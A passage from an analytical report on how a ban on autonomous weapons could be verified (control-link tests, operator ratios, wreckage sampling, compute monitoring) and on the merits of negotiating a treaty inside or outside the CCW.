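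**Control links** are easier to inspect. A drone with no antenna, cable or other link cannot receive an operator's approval after launch. If a drone does have a link, an inspector could cut the link before anyone has marked a target. Under a rule that a person must choose every target, the drone should then circle, land or crash, and it would break the rule if it attacked a dummy vehicle.

The test must allow for terminal guidance, because a drone may legitimately keep attacking a target that a person has already marked. It must also account for missiles that have no antenna and fly to a fixed point chosen before launch. An army could also load compliant software for the test and replace it later.

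Test records could show how a weapon behaves when it encounters civilians, decoys or bad weather. A state can select or invent its own results, so its records would be more convincing if foreign observers chose some of the test targets. Few armies would let a likely enemy do this, but they might accept observers from neutral countries. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges could be a start, though a state would share only what it wanted others to know.

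The ratio of drones to operators can show a lack of human control that examining a single weapon would not. If an army regularly launches 1,000 drones at once with 50 operators, each operator has 20 drones, twice as many as one person could handle even under favourable assumptions. Either the software is choosing targets or the operators are approving attacks with hardly any thought. But outsiders can rarely count the operators, even when they can count the drones in the air, because the operators may be in cellars many kilometres away.

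Wreckage has provided most of the public evidence about Russia's weapons so far. If 5 percent of an army's drones carried forbidden software, investigators who could read the computers from 60 of them, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But wreckage is not a random sample, and armies may encrypt their software. Encryption would hide the list of targets, though investigators could still see that an antenna was missing. A treaty could require states to give a neutral laboratory the means to decrypt captured software, but a state at war would have strong reasons to refuse.

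Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, propose further research. They want states to agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may see, and to use techniques that keep the rest secret. They also suggest monitoring how much computing power armies use to develop AI, hypothesizing that more computing power means greater risk.

That could help with large AI models, which need data centres that other states can find. It would do little about attack drones, whose small recognition programs take far less computing power to train and can run on a $249 module. The paper is mostly about AI in command systems and nuclear crises, and its main model is nuclear arms control, in which a few governments dealt with large physical objects. The researchers acknowledge that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a less encouraging comparison. States have never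 agreed on a formal inspection system for it, partly because private companies and many countries do the same kind of research for peaceful purposes. The researchers expect military AI to be even harder.

No combination of these methods could reliably find a program hidden in a military warehouse. Large-scale use would be easier to detect, because thousands of autonomous attacks would leave wreckage, witnesses and unexplained gaps in the logs. An army that secretly keeps such a program gains little until it uses the program widely, so the breaches that matter most are usually also the easiest to find. The dangerous exception is a surprise attack that decides a war before anybody has examined the wreckage. States that fear such an attack will want defences as well as a rule about software, and perhaps limits on the number of drones near their borders.

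### A treaty without the main producers

States that want a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did with mines and cluster munitions. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think these states should be ready to do so. They could meet at the invitation of a friendly government or use the General Assembly, where the 163 states that voted for negotiations make up 84 percent of the membership.

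The General Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Less than a week later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States also used the Assembly to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 of them voted to adopt. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it has not eliminated any of them.

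SIPRI warns that talks on autonomous weapons could lose some governments' support if they move to another forum, and that any agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers. South Africa and South Korea argued in September against splitting the talks between forums, although South Africa wants negotiations to begin.

Even so, such a treaty could stigmatise autonomous weapons and so influence states that stayed out. Stigma can make a government reluctant to admit using a weapon, and make banks, engineers and allies reluctant to help. India's request to avoid stigmatising new technologies suggests that at least one major military power takes stigma seriously. The effect would probably be strongest for drones that hunt people, though it would be weakest in a country at war whose citizens believe the drones keep their soldiers alive.

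The treaty could also limit supply. Its members could forbid their companies to build autonomous weapons, sell targeting software or help foreign armies install it. That would mainly hurt buyers who need a finished weapon, such as small states and armed groups. It would have much less effect on Russia, which builds its own drones from civilian parts, many of them American. If the United States did not join, the treaty could not make it control the sale of those parts. Japan, where Sony makes the light sensor used in Russia's V2U drone, wants to continue talks within the CCW alongside the major powers.

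A state that joined the treaty would have no right to inspect a hostile neighbour outside it and no promise that the neighbour would limit its own autonomous weapons. States that feared an invasion would therefore be the most likely to stay out or leave, as with the Mine Ban Treaty. Members with allies outside the treaty would also need to decide whether their soldiers could fight alongside autonomous weapons they were not allowed to use.

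### What each route could reverse

None of the possible agreements could remove the knowledge of how to build autonomous weapons. Their likely effects on stocks, use and doctrine differ.

| Agreement | Stocks | Use | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding CCW instrument | Almost no effect | Some restraint, where states already want it | Common standards for testing and approval, which a new government could drop |
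| Binding CCW protocol that the main producers join | Could remove specialised weapons, but not software that armies can reload | Could sharply reduce attacks on people, if wreckage exposes cheating and states fear retaliation | Could keep human approval in training and weapon design |
| Binding treaty outside the CCW, without the main producers | Could keep most members from building stocks | Would restrain members, with weak pressure on others | Would change members' rules and perhaps those of some allies |

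A binding CCW protocol that included the producing states would do the most to reverse the spread, but each of those states can block it or demand a text so weak that it changes nothing. A treaty outside the CCW would most affect states that have not yet bought autonomous weapons, so it would prevent more spread than it reversed. Most states are in this group, and many of them will choose new drones before 2028.

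States that want binding rules can negotiate a protocol within the CCW and draft a stronger treaty outside it at the same time, since nothing in the CCW prevents this. Before 2026 many governments argued that the expert group should finish its work before anyone started parallel talks, and the new mandate lets them repeat that argument for two more years. But if the states that want binding rules start drafting now, they would have a text ready to sign if the 2028 talks fail. The prospect of a separate treaty might also make some of the states now blocking a protocol more willing to compromise.
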